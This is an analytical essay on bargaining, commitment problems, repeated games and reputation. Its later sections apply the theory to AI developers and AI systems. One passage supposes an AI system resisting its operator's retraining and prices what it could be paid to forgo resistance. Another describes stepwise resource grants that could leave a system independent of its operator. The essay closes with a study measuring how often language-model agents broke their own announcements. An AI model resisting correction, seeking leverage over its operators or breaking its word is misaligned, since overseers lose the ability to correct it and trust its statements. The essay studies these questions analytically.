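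Fearon doubts that the advantage of attacking first often causes wars on its own. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in attacking first, but they had lived at peace with the same military technology before that July. He thinks it more plausible that the advantage narrows the range of acceptable settlements and makes other problems harder to overcome.

### Bargaining over the sources of power

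An agreement may itself shift bargaining power by giving one side the means to win the next dispute. In 1939, Finland refused to cede some small islands that Stalin seems to have wanted in order to defend Leningrad. Fearon reports that one of the main reasons was that the Finns believed Stalin would use the islands to press for more. The two countries then fought a war that both had clearly wanted to avoid.

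It sometimes makes sense to concede a source of power. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, shows this with a model in which one side proposes a division of territory in each period, and the other accepts it or fights. The territory each side holds determines its chance of winning a fight in the next period. If small transfers change that chance only slightly, the two sides never fight. The side making the demands takes just enough each time to leave the other indifferent between conceding and fighting.

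The same model can describe two AI developers that bargain over compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI systems. Suppose each starts with half the compute and has a chance of winning a conflict equal to its share. If the discount factor is 0.9 and a conflict would reduce the second developer's payoff by one unit, the first can take one more percentage point of the compute in every round, because fighting over the next point is never worthwhile for the second. The demands continue until the second developer has so little left that it would rather give up the rest than fight.

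The two developers can instead reach a stable division if extra compute adds less to a developer's power. Suppose that, starting from equal shares and even odds, ten more percentage points of compute raise the chance of winning by only four points. The first developer's demands then shrink over time and stop when it holds two-thirds. At that point, the second developer values its remaining third exactly as much as fighting. Fearon's general result is that the side with more at the start tends to eliminate the other if the means of attack are strong, while the two sides settle at a stable division if defence is strong.

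War becomes possible if a small transfer causes a sudden jump in power. Ceding a mountain pass might do this, as might ceding the last block of compute a developer needs to train a system its rival cannot match. In Fearon's model, even a small jump can cause a war if the parties are patient enough, because the losses from fighting occur only once and become negligible compared with an endless stream of benefits. Powell finds it more natural to assume that fighting destroys a fixed fraction of the stream. If that fraction is a tenth, a jump must raise the chance of winning by at least about 11 percentage points to guarantee a war between very patient parties.

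### Investments that weaken the investor

A party may also refuse to do something that would benefit everyone if doing so would weaken its later bargaining position. The second agent in the first example faced a version of this when it declined to spend 60 units on preparations. Economists call this the hold-up problem, in which one party pays for an investment and another can later demand much of the return.

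Powell's chapter on shifting power distinguishes this problem from one in which the investment itself changes who has power. Suppose a party controls 100 units in the first round and can invest 20 of them to raise the second round's total from 100 to 150. Whoever is in power in the second round takes everything, and there is no discounting. The investment is worthwhile for the two parties together, since it adds 50 units for the 20 invested.

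Suppose an investment costs 20 and raises the second-round payoff to the party in power from 100 to 150. If the investor has a 30% chance of being in power in the second round whether or not it invests, its expected return is 0.3 × 50 = 15, so it won't invest. This is the ordinary hold-up problem. With a 60% chance, it would expect 30 and would invest. But if investing lowered that chance from 60% to 40%, the investor would expect a two-round total of 100 + 0.6 × 100 = 160 without the investment and only 80 + 0.4 × 150 = 140 with it. It would refuse, even though investing would leave the two parties with 30 more units between them.

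The same reasoning can lead to wasteful projects. If the investment raised the second round's total by only 10 but increased the investor's chance of being in power from 60% to 80%, the investor would expect 80 + 0.8 × 110 = 168 and would go ahead. A developer deciding whether to share its training methods with a partner faces the opposite incentive. Sharing the methods would make the partnership more productive, but the partner might then no longer need the developer.

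### Are shifts this large common?

Powell concedes that the condition seems to require an implausibly large shift. He suggested in earlier work that differences in economic growth change military power too slowly to cause wars in this way, though he noted that realistic values for such simple models are extremely hard to find. A declining party can also respond to a shock by spending more on arms, which would offset some of the shift.

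The best statistical evidence comes from politics within American states. A party that controls the legislature but expects to lose it can protect its policies by making them harder to change. Powell reports that de Figueiredo found support for this argument by studying which states give governors a line-item veto, the power to strike out single items of a budget. De Figueiredo and Vanden Bergh found that Democrats were more likely to impose procedural rules on state agencies when they expected to lose control. These findings show parties giving something up to protect themselves against a loss of power, but in a setting where a few seats can transfer control of a whole legislature. Powell thinks they have limited relevance to places with weak institutions.

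For civil wars, he points to work by Fearon and Laitin, who chose 30 at random from the 139 that had begun since 1945 and studied each in detail. They found that changes in foreign support for one side were associated with the end of the fighting, and that most of these changes did not seem to result from events in the war. A foreign ally can therefore shift power quickly even if economic growth cannot. But the finding concerns how wars end, so it is indirect evidence about why they begin.

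*The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev 2006) raises a different objection, that the theory doesn't explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. In the simple models, the winner eliminates the loser or takes everything for good, so nobody has to keep a promise afterwards. But most real fighting leaves both sides in existence. If they still have to negotiate, a declining side that attacks may face the same untrustworthy promise after the battle, unless the fighting removed the source of the other side's growth.

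### Slowing the shift or paying for it

A rising side that foresees an attack can gain by giving away some of its new strength, as Fearon notes. He interprets the old European practice of "compensation" in this way. States that gained territory were expected to let their rivals make gains too, which reduced the incentive to attack them. In the worked example, the rising side could give up enough to keep the declining side's chance at 0.66 instead of letting it fall to 0.3. The sum would then be 9.95, just low enough for a deal, and the rising side could get up to 2.8 instead of the 1.8 it would expect if attacked now.

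Slowing the shift can also work, but only if it is slowed a great deal. Suppose the declining side's chance falls by 10 percentage points a round until it reaches 0.3. The first step passes the test, as shown earlier. But after two steps the rising side will be able to secure 0.4 × 9 = 3.6, which is worth 2.92 at the start, and 7.2 + 2.92 is more than 10. The declining side should therefore fight at once, even though no single step would justify it. If the chance falls by 5 points a round instead, the sum never exceeds about 9.6 for any future round, so a bargain is possible throughout.

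Both remedies require the rising side to keep to the limit. A promise to grow slowly is no more credible than a promise to demand little, unless the declining side could see faster growth early or that growth would take a long time. Destroying a weapons factory is more convincing than promising not to use it, because the declining side would have time to act while the rising side rebuilt it.

The declining side can also try to preserve the balance by arming, but this may cost more than it saves. Powell quotes a 1953 letter from President Eisenhower to his secretary of state. Eisenhower seems to have believed that deterring the Soviet Union would work, but he worried that the cost of doing so indefinitely would drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship.

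### Systems whose abilities change quickly

The objection that large shifts are rare is weakest for AI, because it relies on economies and armies growing slowly. A new model or training method can change a system's abilities between one round of bargaining and the next. But bargaining power depends on what a party can secure by force or by leaving, which may change much less than its abilities. A developer with a better model gains little bargaining power if its rival can obtain a similar one within the same round. A more capable system may be unable to secure much more than its predecessor if it has no additional access to money, compute or machinery.

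Compensating a rival could work better with AI models than with territory. A developer can give a rival a copy of a model and keep using the original, and the transfer is credible because the developer cannot easily take the copy back. But it also spreads any dangerous abilities the model has, and it restores the balance of power only until the next model. Limits on growth look more promising for compute than for algorithms. Large computing facilities take time to build and are hard to hide, so the other side would have some warning of a breach, whereas a better algorithm could remain secret until its owner used it. If neither side can tell how strong the other has become, they also face the problem of private information again.

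Making growth conditional on performance would suit cases where one party controls what the other needs. For example, an operator could expand an AI system's access to resources in small steps, taking each step only after the system had kept its side of the agreement. This works as long as the operator can still withhold the next step. The operator also has to judge the whole series in advance, as the example of 10 points a round shows, because individually harmless steps can end with a system that no longer needs anything from the operator.

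An AI system that expects its operator to retrain it is in the position of the declining side, but agreement may be much easier to reach. Suppose the system has a 5% chance of resisting successfully now and none afterwards. With the same total and the same losses from conflict, resistance is worth 0.05 × 9 = 0.45 units to it. The operator could give it that much from the first round's unit, before the shift occurs, without promising anything about the future. This works only if the system values something the operator can give it now and its chance of success is no higher than about 11%. Above that, resistance would be worth more than the whole first-round unit, and the operator would have to promise something for later.

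## Repeated dealing as a means of enforcement

The first agent in the worked example could break its word in the second round without losing anything, because the two agents would not deal with each other again. If they expect to deal again, a breach puts the gains from later rounds at risk, so an agreement may hold even though nobody enforces it.

The usual test case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so in a single round both defect.

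Now suppose they play indefinitely and both follow what *Reputation and Repeated Games*, a textbook chapter, calls the Grim Strategy: cooperate until somebody defects, then defect forever. Cooperating is worth 3 in every round. Defecting is worth 5 once and 1 in every later round. Cooperation therefore holds if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

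The threat is credible because a player who expects the other to defect forever can do no better than defect too.

The discount factor, δ, must reflect everything that makes the next round count for less, including the chance that it never comes. If a player gives next round's payoff a weight of 0.9 but there is only a 50% chance of a next round, δ is 0.45 and cooperation fails. δ also falls as the time between rounds grows. A party that discounts the future by 10% a year has a δ of 0.9 if rounds are a year apart, but only 0.35 if they are a decade apart.

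Repetition would not sustain the agreement to divide 100 units into 55 and 45 if the first agent's outside option stayed at 60, because that agent would lose 5 units in every round by keeping it, however patient it was. If its outside option is instead 60 in half of all rounds and 20 in the other half, leaving for good when the option is 60 gains 5 units at once but loses an average of 15 in each later round. The agent should therefore stay if its discount factor δ is at least 0.25. Its threat to leave unless it gets 75 is then not credible, and the second agent can refuse.

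### Too many agreements hold

Threats of this kind can support many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, state the general result, known as the folk theorem. It covers any pair of average payoffs that the players could achieve together and that gives each more than it could guarantee itself against a hostile opponent. If the players are patient enough, some subgame-perfect equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game yields those payoffs.

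In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can guarantee itself 1 per round. Suppose the second player always cooperates while the first defects in every other round. The first player then averages 4 and the second 1.5. If any departure from this pattern leads to permanent defection, the second player will go along with it as long as the discount factor δ is above about 0.84. At the same discount factor, cooperation by both players in every round would also be an equilibrium, and so would defection by both in every round.

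The folk theorem doesn't select among the equilibria it allows. Two patient parties may have many agreements that would hold, and they still have to settle on one even though they prefer different ones. The problem Nash tried to solve, how to divide the surplus, therefore becomes a problem of which equilibrium the parties expect each other to play.

The parties' past behaviour gives little basis for predicting whether they will keep cooperating. *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games* (Rasmusen 1992) shows that perfect equilibrium rules out almost no observable behaviour over any finite stretch of an infinitely repeated game. Twenty rounds of kept promises are consistent with an equilibrium in which cooperation continues and with one in which it stops in the twenty-first. An observer who expects it to continue is relying on something outside the theory, such as habit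 or an explicit understanding between the parties.

### Sharing good and bad luck

A bargain about the future is more like mutual insurance than a prisoner's dilemma, because whoever is ahead at the time is tempted to break it, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma both players face the same temptation in every round. Kocherlakota (1993), in *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment*, analysed mutual insurance between two agents who can see each other's income but cannot bind themselves to share it.

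Suppose that in each round one agent draws 3 units and the other draws 1, at even odds, and neither can store anything. The utility of an amount is its natural logarithm. Equal sharing gives each agent ln 2 ≈ 0.693 per round. On its own, each would average ½ ln 3 + ½ ln 1 ≈ 0.549, so the arrangement is worth 0.144 per round to each. But the agent that has just drawn 3 can gain ln 3 − ln 2 ≈ 0.405 by keeping everything. If that ends the sharing for good, the lucky agent will share equally only if

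0.405 ≤ 0.144 × δ/(1 − δ),

which requires δ to be at least about 0.74. Below that, no other fixed division works either, because it would give one agent less than half and that agent would leave even sooner.

The agents can still share something. The first small gift costs the lucky agent little, because a unit is worth a third as much to someone with 3 as to someone with 1. If the lucky agent always hands over a tiny amount x, it loses x/3 in utility now. In each later round it has an even chance of gaining x or losing x/3, an average gain of x/3. Some sharing is therefore possible whenever δ is above 0.5. The most they can share depends on δ as follows:

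| Discount factor | Lucky agent keeps | Unlucky agent ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 3 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 2.59 | 1.41 |
| 0.7 | 2.16 | 1.84 |
| 0.74 or more | 2 | 2 |

### Terms that move only when they must

Thomas and Worrall (1988), in *Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts*, studied a firm and a worker who agree on a wage, though either can leave and trade at the market wage, which fluctuates. For each market wage, there is a range of contract wages at which neither would leave. They found that the best self-enforcing contract leaves the wage unchanged if it is within the current range, and otherwise moves it to the nearest wage in the range.

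Suppose the range is 9 to 11 when the market wage is 9, and 12 to 14 when the market wage is 14. A worker earning 10 gets a rise to 12 when the market wage goes up to 14. When the market wage falls back to 9, the contract wage drops only to 11, so the worker keeps part of the rise.

The same rule applies to the two agents who draw 3 or 1. Suppose δ is 0.8 and the first agent, having drawn 3 at the start, bargains for terms that give it 2.5 units in every round and the second agent 1.5. These terms last until the second agent draws 3, when it would leave unless its share rose to at least 1.93. From then on the first agent gets 2.07 and the second 1.93, whatever they draw, because neither has a reason to leave. The first agent keeps only a little of its early advantage. Critch and Russell's weights, by contrast, can change with every observation, whether or not either agent is tempted to leave.

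Kocherlakota (1996), in *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment*, proves that if the parties are patient enough for some fixed division to hold, every efficient agreement eventually settles on one. If they are less patient, the shares keep changing with their luck, and imperfect insurance is the best they can do.

Ligon, Thomas and Worrall (2002), in *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment*, added rounds in which both households have the same income. When full sharing is not possible, a household that received help can keep making payments in these equal-income rounds, much as if repaying a loan. The next time only one household has a loss, the old debt is forgotten and a new one begins.

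In their worked case, each household loses half its income with probability 0.1 in every round. Full sharing then requires a discount factor above 0.965, and no sharing is possible below 0.855. These thresholds are much higher than 0.74 and 0.5 because a household needs help only in the 9% of rounds when it alone has a loss. An agreement that rarely pays out is worth little per round, so the prospect of losing it is a weak deterrent.

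Sharing is also harder to sustain when luck lasts longer. In the example with draws of 3 and 1, suppose the agent that draws 3 has a 90% chance of drawing it again in the next round. The discount factor needed for equal sharing then rises from 0.74 to about 0.93. If the lucky agent will stay lucky forever, it won't share at any discount factor. Repetition can therefore sustain a bargain between parties who take turns being stronger, but it is much less effective between a rising party and a declining one.

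A penalty for breach can make up for some impatience. At a δ of 0.7, the agents could share equally if the lucky one also lost about 7% of a single round's consumption by breaking the agreement. Ligon and colleagues allow for such penalties, which in a village might be pressure from neighbours or a reprimand from the council.

They tested the model on six years of data from about 35 households in each of three Indian villages. It explained how a household's consumption responded to changes in its income, which a model of full sharing could not do. It did worse at explaining differences between households, since wealthier ones consumed less than it predicted. Because the model includes penalties, its success is not evidence that the value of future dealings would be enough to enforce promises without them. Still, the villages are a rare case of people apparently keeping costly promises in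 roughly the pattern the theory predicts.

### Punishments that both sides would cancel

Schelling observed that once a threat has failed to deter, both sides would like to cancel it. The same is true of the Grim Strategy. After a single defection, both players get 1 in every round when they could have 3. But if both expect to overlook a defection, a player can gain 2 by defecting without losing anything later, and the original cooperation collapses.

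Myerson's second game has the same weakness, because once a player has failed to show restraint, each player would gain 30 in the last round by overlooking it. Ray (2006) describes this as a paradox in the lecture notes *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*. We assume that players can agree on a good equilibrium at the start, but if they can renegotiate later, they may lose the threats that made it possible.

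Farrell and Maskin proposed a test for agreements that survive such talks, and Bernheim and Ray developed the same idea independently. An equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if no course it prescribes after one history is better for both players than the course it prescribes after another. The Grim Strategy fails because both players prefer the course it prescribes when nobody has defected to the punishment it prescribes after a defection.

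A punishment passes the test only if it leaves the injured party at least as well off as cooperation would. In the prisoner's dilemma, the defector can do penance by cooperating for a round while the other player defects. The injured player gets 5 instead of 3, and so has no wish to cancel the punishment. The defector gets 0, and then both return to cooperation. A player considering defection compares 5 + 0 with 3 + 3δ over the two rounds, so one round of penance is enough to deter defection if δ is at least 2/3.

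A defector might also refuse to do penance. It would get 1 instead of 0 in that round, but the penance would start again in the next, delaying the return to a payoff of 3. With one round of penance, the defector does better to accept it if δ is above 1/3. With two rounds, refusing is more tempting than the original breach, and the arrangement needs a δ of about 0.58. The Grim Strategy requires 0.5, only slightly less, so in this game the players lose little by being free to renegotiate.

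Farrell and Maskin's theorem extends this to other games between two patient players. A pair of payoffs can survive renegotiation if, for each player, some punishment keeps that player below its agreed payoff, even if it resists, and gives the other player at least its own agreed payoff. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found an error in the proof and fixed it by making the conditions slightly stricter. Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, showed that in almost all two-player games, sufficiently patient players have at least one efficient equilibrium that survives renegotiation.

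Risk-sharing arrangements can also withstand renegotiation. Ligon and colleagues point out that households need not stop sharing after a breach. They can move to the efficient terms that are worst for the household that broke the agreement. That household then gets no more than it would on its own, while the other gets all the gains from sharing and so would refuse to renegotiate. The threshold of 0.74 therefore still holds, although the simplest way to derive it uses a punishment that hurts both households.

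Renegotiation can interrupt cooperation at intervals without ending it. In one of Ray's examples, a lender can make a borrower use either a good project or a bad one. The lender earns the same interest from both, so threatening to insist on the bad project costs it nothing. Suppose a fixed penalty for default makes a loan of 10 safe in the last round, and the added threat raises the safe loan to 12 one round earlier and 14.4 the round before that. If the bad project can use only 13, insisting on it in the 14.4 round would cost the lender interest too, so both sides would agree to drop the threat. One round earlier still, the lender can safely lend only 10, and the safe loan grows again in the rounds before that.

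The test is also quite permissive. Defecting in every round passes it, because the players then have nothing better to switch to within the same equilibrium. Farrell and Maskin's stricter version also compares an equilibrium with other credible equilibria, but in some games no equilibrium satisfies it. The players in these models also do not make actual proposals to renegotiate. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, a later attempt to fill this gap, describes finding a satisfactory treatment as a longstanding challenge.

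### When each settlement sets a precedent

A breach can end an agreement or trigger a punishment. In many negotiations it also changes the starting point for the next round, because a party that once accepted 30% will find it hard to insist on half. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei 2025) studies a model in which each settlement becomes the default for the next round.

In every round, two players divide one unit. Each can stay flexible or give up a small amount of payoff to commit to demanding between half and all of it. If their demands are incompatible, they lose that round's unit. If only one player commits, that player gets what it demanded. If both stay flexible, they repeat their most recent division.

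Pei proves that when settlements affect later defaults, the players are patient, and committing lowers their payoffs only slightly, there are equilibria in which both demand exactly half of the unit in almost every round. Without the link between settlements and later defaults, the players would never commit to anything less than the whole. This is surprising because one would expect the link to make them more aggressive, since a player who wins the whole unit today is likely to get most of it for a long time.

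The equilibrium depends on a small amount of randomness. If both players were certain to demand half, either could save the cost of committing by staying flexible. But the other would then want to demand everything and set a very favourable precedent. Each therefore demands half nearly always, stays flexible occasionally and demands everything very rarely. A player who demands everything will almost certainly meet a demand for half and get nothing in that round. Staying flexible risks losing that round's unit and nearly all the later ones.

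Suppose the utility of a share is its square root, δ is 0.99 and committing lowers a player's utility by 0.01. When the default is an even split, each player demands half about 97.6% of the time, stays flexible about 2.4% of the time and demands the whole unit roughly once in 7,000 rounds. Each expects an average utility of 0.697, compared with 0.707 from an even split without the loss from committing. One player gets the whole unit, and with it the precedent, about once in 150,000 rounds.

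This arrangement never requires the players to destroy much value as a punishment. After any history, even one neither expected, they lose very little compared with the best they could do together, so they have almost nothing to gain from renegotiating. They can also reach a fair division when the first default is lopsided, provided it gives both of them something.

Pei's result is encouraging for bargains in which one side could exploit an early concession forever. But it shows only that fair division is possible, because the model has other equilibria. It also assumes that the players can bind themselves within each round, for example by making a public announcement they cannot take back, and that they stay equally strong throughout. Even a player who captures the precedent, and so gets nearly all of each later unit, cannot stop the other from making demands.

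### Where repetition fails

A known last round can undo cooperation from the start, as in Myerson's first game. The parties needn't expect to deal forever, but they must not know which round will be the last. If they know they will play the prisoner's dilemma exactly 20 times, both defect throughout. If instead each round has a 5% chance of being the last, they still expect 20 rounds on average, but δ can be as high as 0.95 and they can cooperate. Ligon and colleagues add that a direct penalty for breach can stop an agreement from unravelling even if the parties know when it will end.

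Repetition also fails if a party can hide a breach for long enough. Kocherlakota's agents always see each other's income, which he considers reasonable in a family or a small village. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma a player can defect for k rounds before the other notices. It gains 2 in each of those rounds and loses 2 in each round after them, so cooperation requires

δᵏ ≥ 0.5.

The threshold is 0.5 if the other player notices a defection after one round, 0.79 if it takes three rounds, and 0.93 if it takes ten. If the players wrongly see a defection in 5% of rounds, the Grim Strategy ends their cooperation after 20 rounds on average. A shorter punishment limits the damage from false alarms but deters less. Reputation also matters when a party doesn't know what kind of partner it is facing.

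Decision-makers can be impatient because of their position. A minister who expects to lose office next year may put little weight on a relationship that will benefit the country for decades. Dividing a long agreement into frequent small exchanges raises the discount factor between rounds and reduces what a party can gain from a single breach.

Patience stops helping if a single breach can end the game in the breaker's favour. Suppose a player that defects can disable the other, then collect 5 in every round without fear of retaliation. Breaking the agreement is worth 5/(1 − δ) and keeping it only 3/(1 − δ), so the agreement fails at every discount factor, and a more patient player gains more from breaking it. If a defection is decisive only with probability q and otherwise leads to permanent defection on both sides, cooperation requires

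q ≤ 1 − 1/(2δ).

With a δ of 0.9, q can be up to 44%. Even for extremely patient players, the limit is 50%.

### Growing in balance

A pact between the United States and China to share future resources would face this difficulty if one of them could gain a decisive strategic advantage. Forethought suggests that the two could turn the pact into a repeated game by growing in proportion to each other, so that neither comes close to such an advantage. If one grew too fast or tried to seize a larger share, the other would retaliate while it still could. This works only if each side can observe the other's resources and capabilities, no single breach can be decisive, and both are patient enough to value later cooperation.

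Arms control offers some precedent. The treaties that limited American and Soviet nuclear arsenals relied on satellites and on-site inspections, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted defences so that each side stayed vulnerable to the other. Forethought suggests that rivals in AI might likewise preserve a way to disable each other's capabilities, even though this would somewhat reduce their own.

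Balanced growth would prevent the shifts in power that cause bargaining to break down in Powell's model. The plan can also work with some imbalance, because both sides in Forethought's model are risk-averse. How much imbalance is acceptable depends on how much a side would lose if it tried to seize everything and failed. If it would lose half its 5,000 units, an attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of success is more than 50%. If it would lose just a tenth to retaliation, a 13% chance is enough.

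A more severe response deters more, but it may not survive renegotiation. If each side can disable the other only by damaging itself, both would prefer to call off the retaliation after a breach. A more credible response would let the injured side grow faster than the other until it had regained its position and gained something extra. The injured side would have no reason to cancel this, but the side that broke the agreement would have to hold back its own growth, and it would do so only while the injured side could still hurt it.

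How far one side can pull ahead before the other responds matters more than speed. Suppose a two-to-one lead would be decisive. A side that secretly grows 10% more than agreed in every round needs eight rounds to have twice its rival's resources, which gives inspectors time to notice. At 50% more per round, it needs only two. Forethought worries that a state could relatively easily build up the key technologies for breaking away in secret, and thinks a balance based on mutual deterrence may be too fragile. The worry about secrecy seems better founded for algorithms than for computing facilities, which are harder to hide.

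Some imbalances would also arise without anyone cheating. If one side makes a discovery that puts it ahead, the plan requires it to slow down or share the discovery, just as the agent that draws 3 has to give up a unit. It has good reason to do this if its rival is just as likely as it is to make the next one. But if AI systems speed up AI research, the side that is ahead may expect to make the next discovery too, and would then gain much less from a rule that makes the leader share.

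## Reputation, and how language-model agents treat their own announcements

In the repeated games discussed so far, each player knew what the other wanted. In practice, a party often doesn't know whether its partner always keeps its word or does so only when that serves its interests. An agent's reputation is what others believe about the kind of agent it is. Even a selfish agent may gain by acting like an honest one, so reputation can sustain agreements that would otherwise fail because the players know which round is last.

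### A small chance of honesty

Suppose an agent makes a promise to a new partner in each of 100 rounds. Each partner sees the agent's whole record before deciding whether to rely on the promise. If the partner doesn't rely on it, both get nothing. If the partner relies on it and the agent keeps it, each gains 1. If the agent breaks it, the agent gains 2 and the partner loses 1.

If everyone knows the agent is selfish, trust unravels backwards from the last round and nobody ever relies on it.

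Now suppose the partners think there is a 1% chance that the agent always keeps its word. In the last round, a partner needs that chance to be at least 50%. With two rounds left, 25% is enough, because a selfish agent will sometimes keep its promise in order to be trusted once more. If it does so a third of the time, the partner expects the promise to hold with probability

0.25 + 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.5,

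and a kept promise raises the chance that the agent is honest to 0.25 ÷ 0.5 = 50%, just enough for the last round.

The required chance halves with each additional round remaining. With seven rounds left, it is 1/128, or about 0.8%, below the 1% the partners start with. They therefore rely on the agent until only six rounds remain, and even a selfish agent keeps its first 93 promises.

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, used this idea to explain why people cooperate in a game where theory predicts constant defection. In the best-known version, one player might be committed to tit for tat, cooperating at first and then copying the other's last move. A selfish player gains by imitating such a player until the end is near. The upper limit on the number of rounds in which anyone defects depends on the chance of meeting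 a tit-for-tat player, but not on the length of the game. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the model experimentally and concluded that it appears to predict behaviour well.

In the example, however, the partners learn nothing from the first 93 kept promises. An honest agent and a selfish one would both have kept them, so the chance that the agent is honest is still 1%. A kept promise is evidence of honesty only if a selfish agent might have broken it. This matters for bargains about the future, because a party that expects to become much stronger has good reason to keep every small promise until then, whether it is honest or selfish.

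### How much doubt an honest agent must overcome

The folk theorem allows so many equilibria that a patient agent might keep its word forever without anyone trusting it. *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1989) showed that, under certain conditions, a small chance that the agent is honest rules this out, even in a game with no last round.

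Suppose again that partners start with a 1% belief that the agent always keeps its word, and that it does in fact keep every promise. By Bayes' rule, each kept promise changes the belief as follows:

new belief = old belief ÷ probability the partner gave to the promise being kept.

When an agent keeps a promise that its partner thought had at most an even chance of being kept, the belief that the agent is honest at least doubles. Starting from 1%, six such rounds raise it to at least 64%. The next partner must then think the agent will probably keep its promise, because an honest agent would certainly do so. An agent that keeps every promise therefore faces at most six rounds of serious doubt. These rounds can come at any time, since a kept promise never lowers the belief.

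In the worst case, the agent loses its first six rounds of business and gets 1 in every later round. With a discount factor of 0.99, it still secures 0.99⁶ ≈ 94% of what it would get if everyone always relied on it, but with a discount factor of 0.9, it secures only 53%. Lowering the starting belief from one in a thousand to one in a million only raises the limit on rounds of doubt from nine to 19.

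The argument requires that partners who doubt the agent still see what it does. If doubt keeps them away and leaves the agent with no promise to keep, their belief in it cannot rise. The argument also assumes that each partner cares only about its own round. Two powers bargaining over the future both have long horizons, so one might refuse to rely on the other's promise, even if it expects the promise to hold, because it fears the later consequences of doing so.

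### A reputation for refusing to give way

A reputation for never lowering a demand also helps in bargaining. Abreu and Gul (2000) built the standard model of this, which *Reputational Bargaining and Inefficient Technology Adoption* (Pei and Vairo, 2023) describes and extends. Each side states a demand, and each might be an obstinate agent that will never accept less. If the demands are incompatible, both sides wait until one concedes.

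Suppose two agents each demand 60% of a surplus, think there is a 1% chance that the other is obstinate, and discount the future at 10% a year. A selfish agent can concede now and take 40%. If it waits, it loses about 4 points a year but gains 20 points if the other concedes first, so it is indifferent between conceding and waiting if the other concedes at a rate of 4/20, or 20% a year.

When both concede at that rate, the first concession comes after two and a half years on average. A selfish agent can expect a present value of only 40% of the surplus, so about a fifth is lost to delay. As the wait continues, each looks increasingly likely to be obstinate, and if neither has conceded after about 23 years, both are certainly obstinate.

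An agent can shorten the wait by asking for less. Suppose the second agent demands only half, and the first still thinks there is a 1% chance that the second will never accept less. A selfish second agent would now concede at a rate of 50% a year, and a selfish first agent at 40%. Holding out therefore builds the second agent's reputation for obstinacy faster than the first's, so the first gives way immediately with a probability of about 60%. If the chance of obstinacy on each side were one in a million, that probability would be about 94%.

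Reputation does not always cause much delay. Pei and Vairo point out that bargaining in Abreu and Gul's model becomes efficient as obstinate agents become vanishingly rare. But delay returns if a seller has private information about its costs. In Pei and Vairo's model, a seller can adopt a technology that lowers its production cost, and the buyer cannot see whether it has done so. The buyer may offer a price between the two possible costs. A high-cost seller would lose money by accepting, so it can credibly hold out for the whole surplus. A low-cost seller would imitate it unless getting the higher price required a long wait.

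This creates a hold-up problem that gets worse when more is at stake. Adoption is delayed and too low if and only if the technology's social benefit is large enough, so a better technology may be less likely to be adopted.

An agent known never to give way could be a dependable partner once the terms are settled, but it is hard to negotiate with. Partners also need to know which terms it is stubborn about. A record of refusing to concede in negotiations is no evidence that the agent will stick to terms it later dislikes.

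### What a reputation attaches to

Reputation models assume that the agent whose record the partners study is the agent that will act next. This is usually close enough to true for a person or a firm, but not for an AI system, which others can copy, retrain, rename or replace.

A reputation could attach to the weights, the learned numbers that largely determine how a model behaves. If a model has a lasting disposition to keep its word, that disposition is most likely in the weights. But a partner can rarely check which weights it is dealing with, and an operator can give a model instructions that change its behaviour without changing the weights.

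A version name is easier to observe, but the developer may change what lies behind it. Suppose a partner is 64% confident that a system is honest when the developer retrains it. If there is an even chance that retraining has replaced its disposition with a fresh draw from a population in which 1% of systems are honest, the partner's confidence falls to

0.5 × 64% + 0.5 × 1% = 32.5%,

and it stops relying on the system. The prospect of retraining also weakens a selfish system's reason to build a reputation, because it may not be the one to benefit.

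If many copies of a model share a name, a breach by one is evidence about them all. This strengthens the incentive to keep promises if the copies care about each other's results, since one breach could lose business for thousands of them. But a copy that cares only about its own task can break a promise for its own gain and damage the reputation that the others built.

If an agent can rename itself after a breach, its punishment can be no worse than the treatment newcomers get. In the promise game, breaking a promise gains the agent 1. If its discount factor is 0.9 and partners avoid every newcomer for two rounds, an agent that renames itself after a breach loses 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, which is enough to deter it. However, honest newcomers also have to wait two rounds. No waiting period would deter a breach worth 10, because all the later rounds together are worth only 9.

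Developers and operators usually last longer than model versions. A developer may lose customers if any copy of its model breaks an agreement, but it often doesn't choose the deals or even know about them. An operator sets the system's aims and keeps most of the gains, so a reputation attached to the operator is probably the best deterrent in ordinary commerce, provided the operator can't easily change its name. Knowing the version also helps a partner predict behaviour, but only if the version behaves consistently across situations.

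### Broken announcements in repeated games

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Meta's Llama-4-Maverick. Five agents played the same game for ten rounds, each with three stages. First, each agent privately wrote down what it intended to do and what it would announce. The agents then made public announcements in turn, each seeing the earlier ones. Finally, each agent saw all the announcements and privately chose its action.

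After each round, the agents saw everyone's actions and payoffs and rated their trust in each other from 1 to 5. They received these ratings, with short written assessments, when planning the next round. The experiment covered six games and 126 conditions, of which 18 used five copies of the same model and 108 mixed two models. Running each condition 20 times produced about 126,000 observations, each of one agent in one round.

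In groups of a single model, the agents broke their announcements this often:

| Game | Source of conflict | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | Diners split the bill equally, which rewards expensive orders | 97% | 27% | 98% |
| El Farol Bar | Going out is enjoyable only if fewer than half go | 49% | 37% | 99% |
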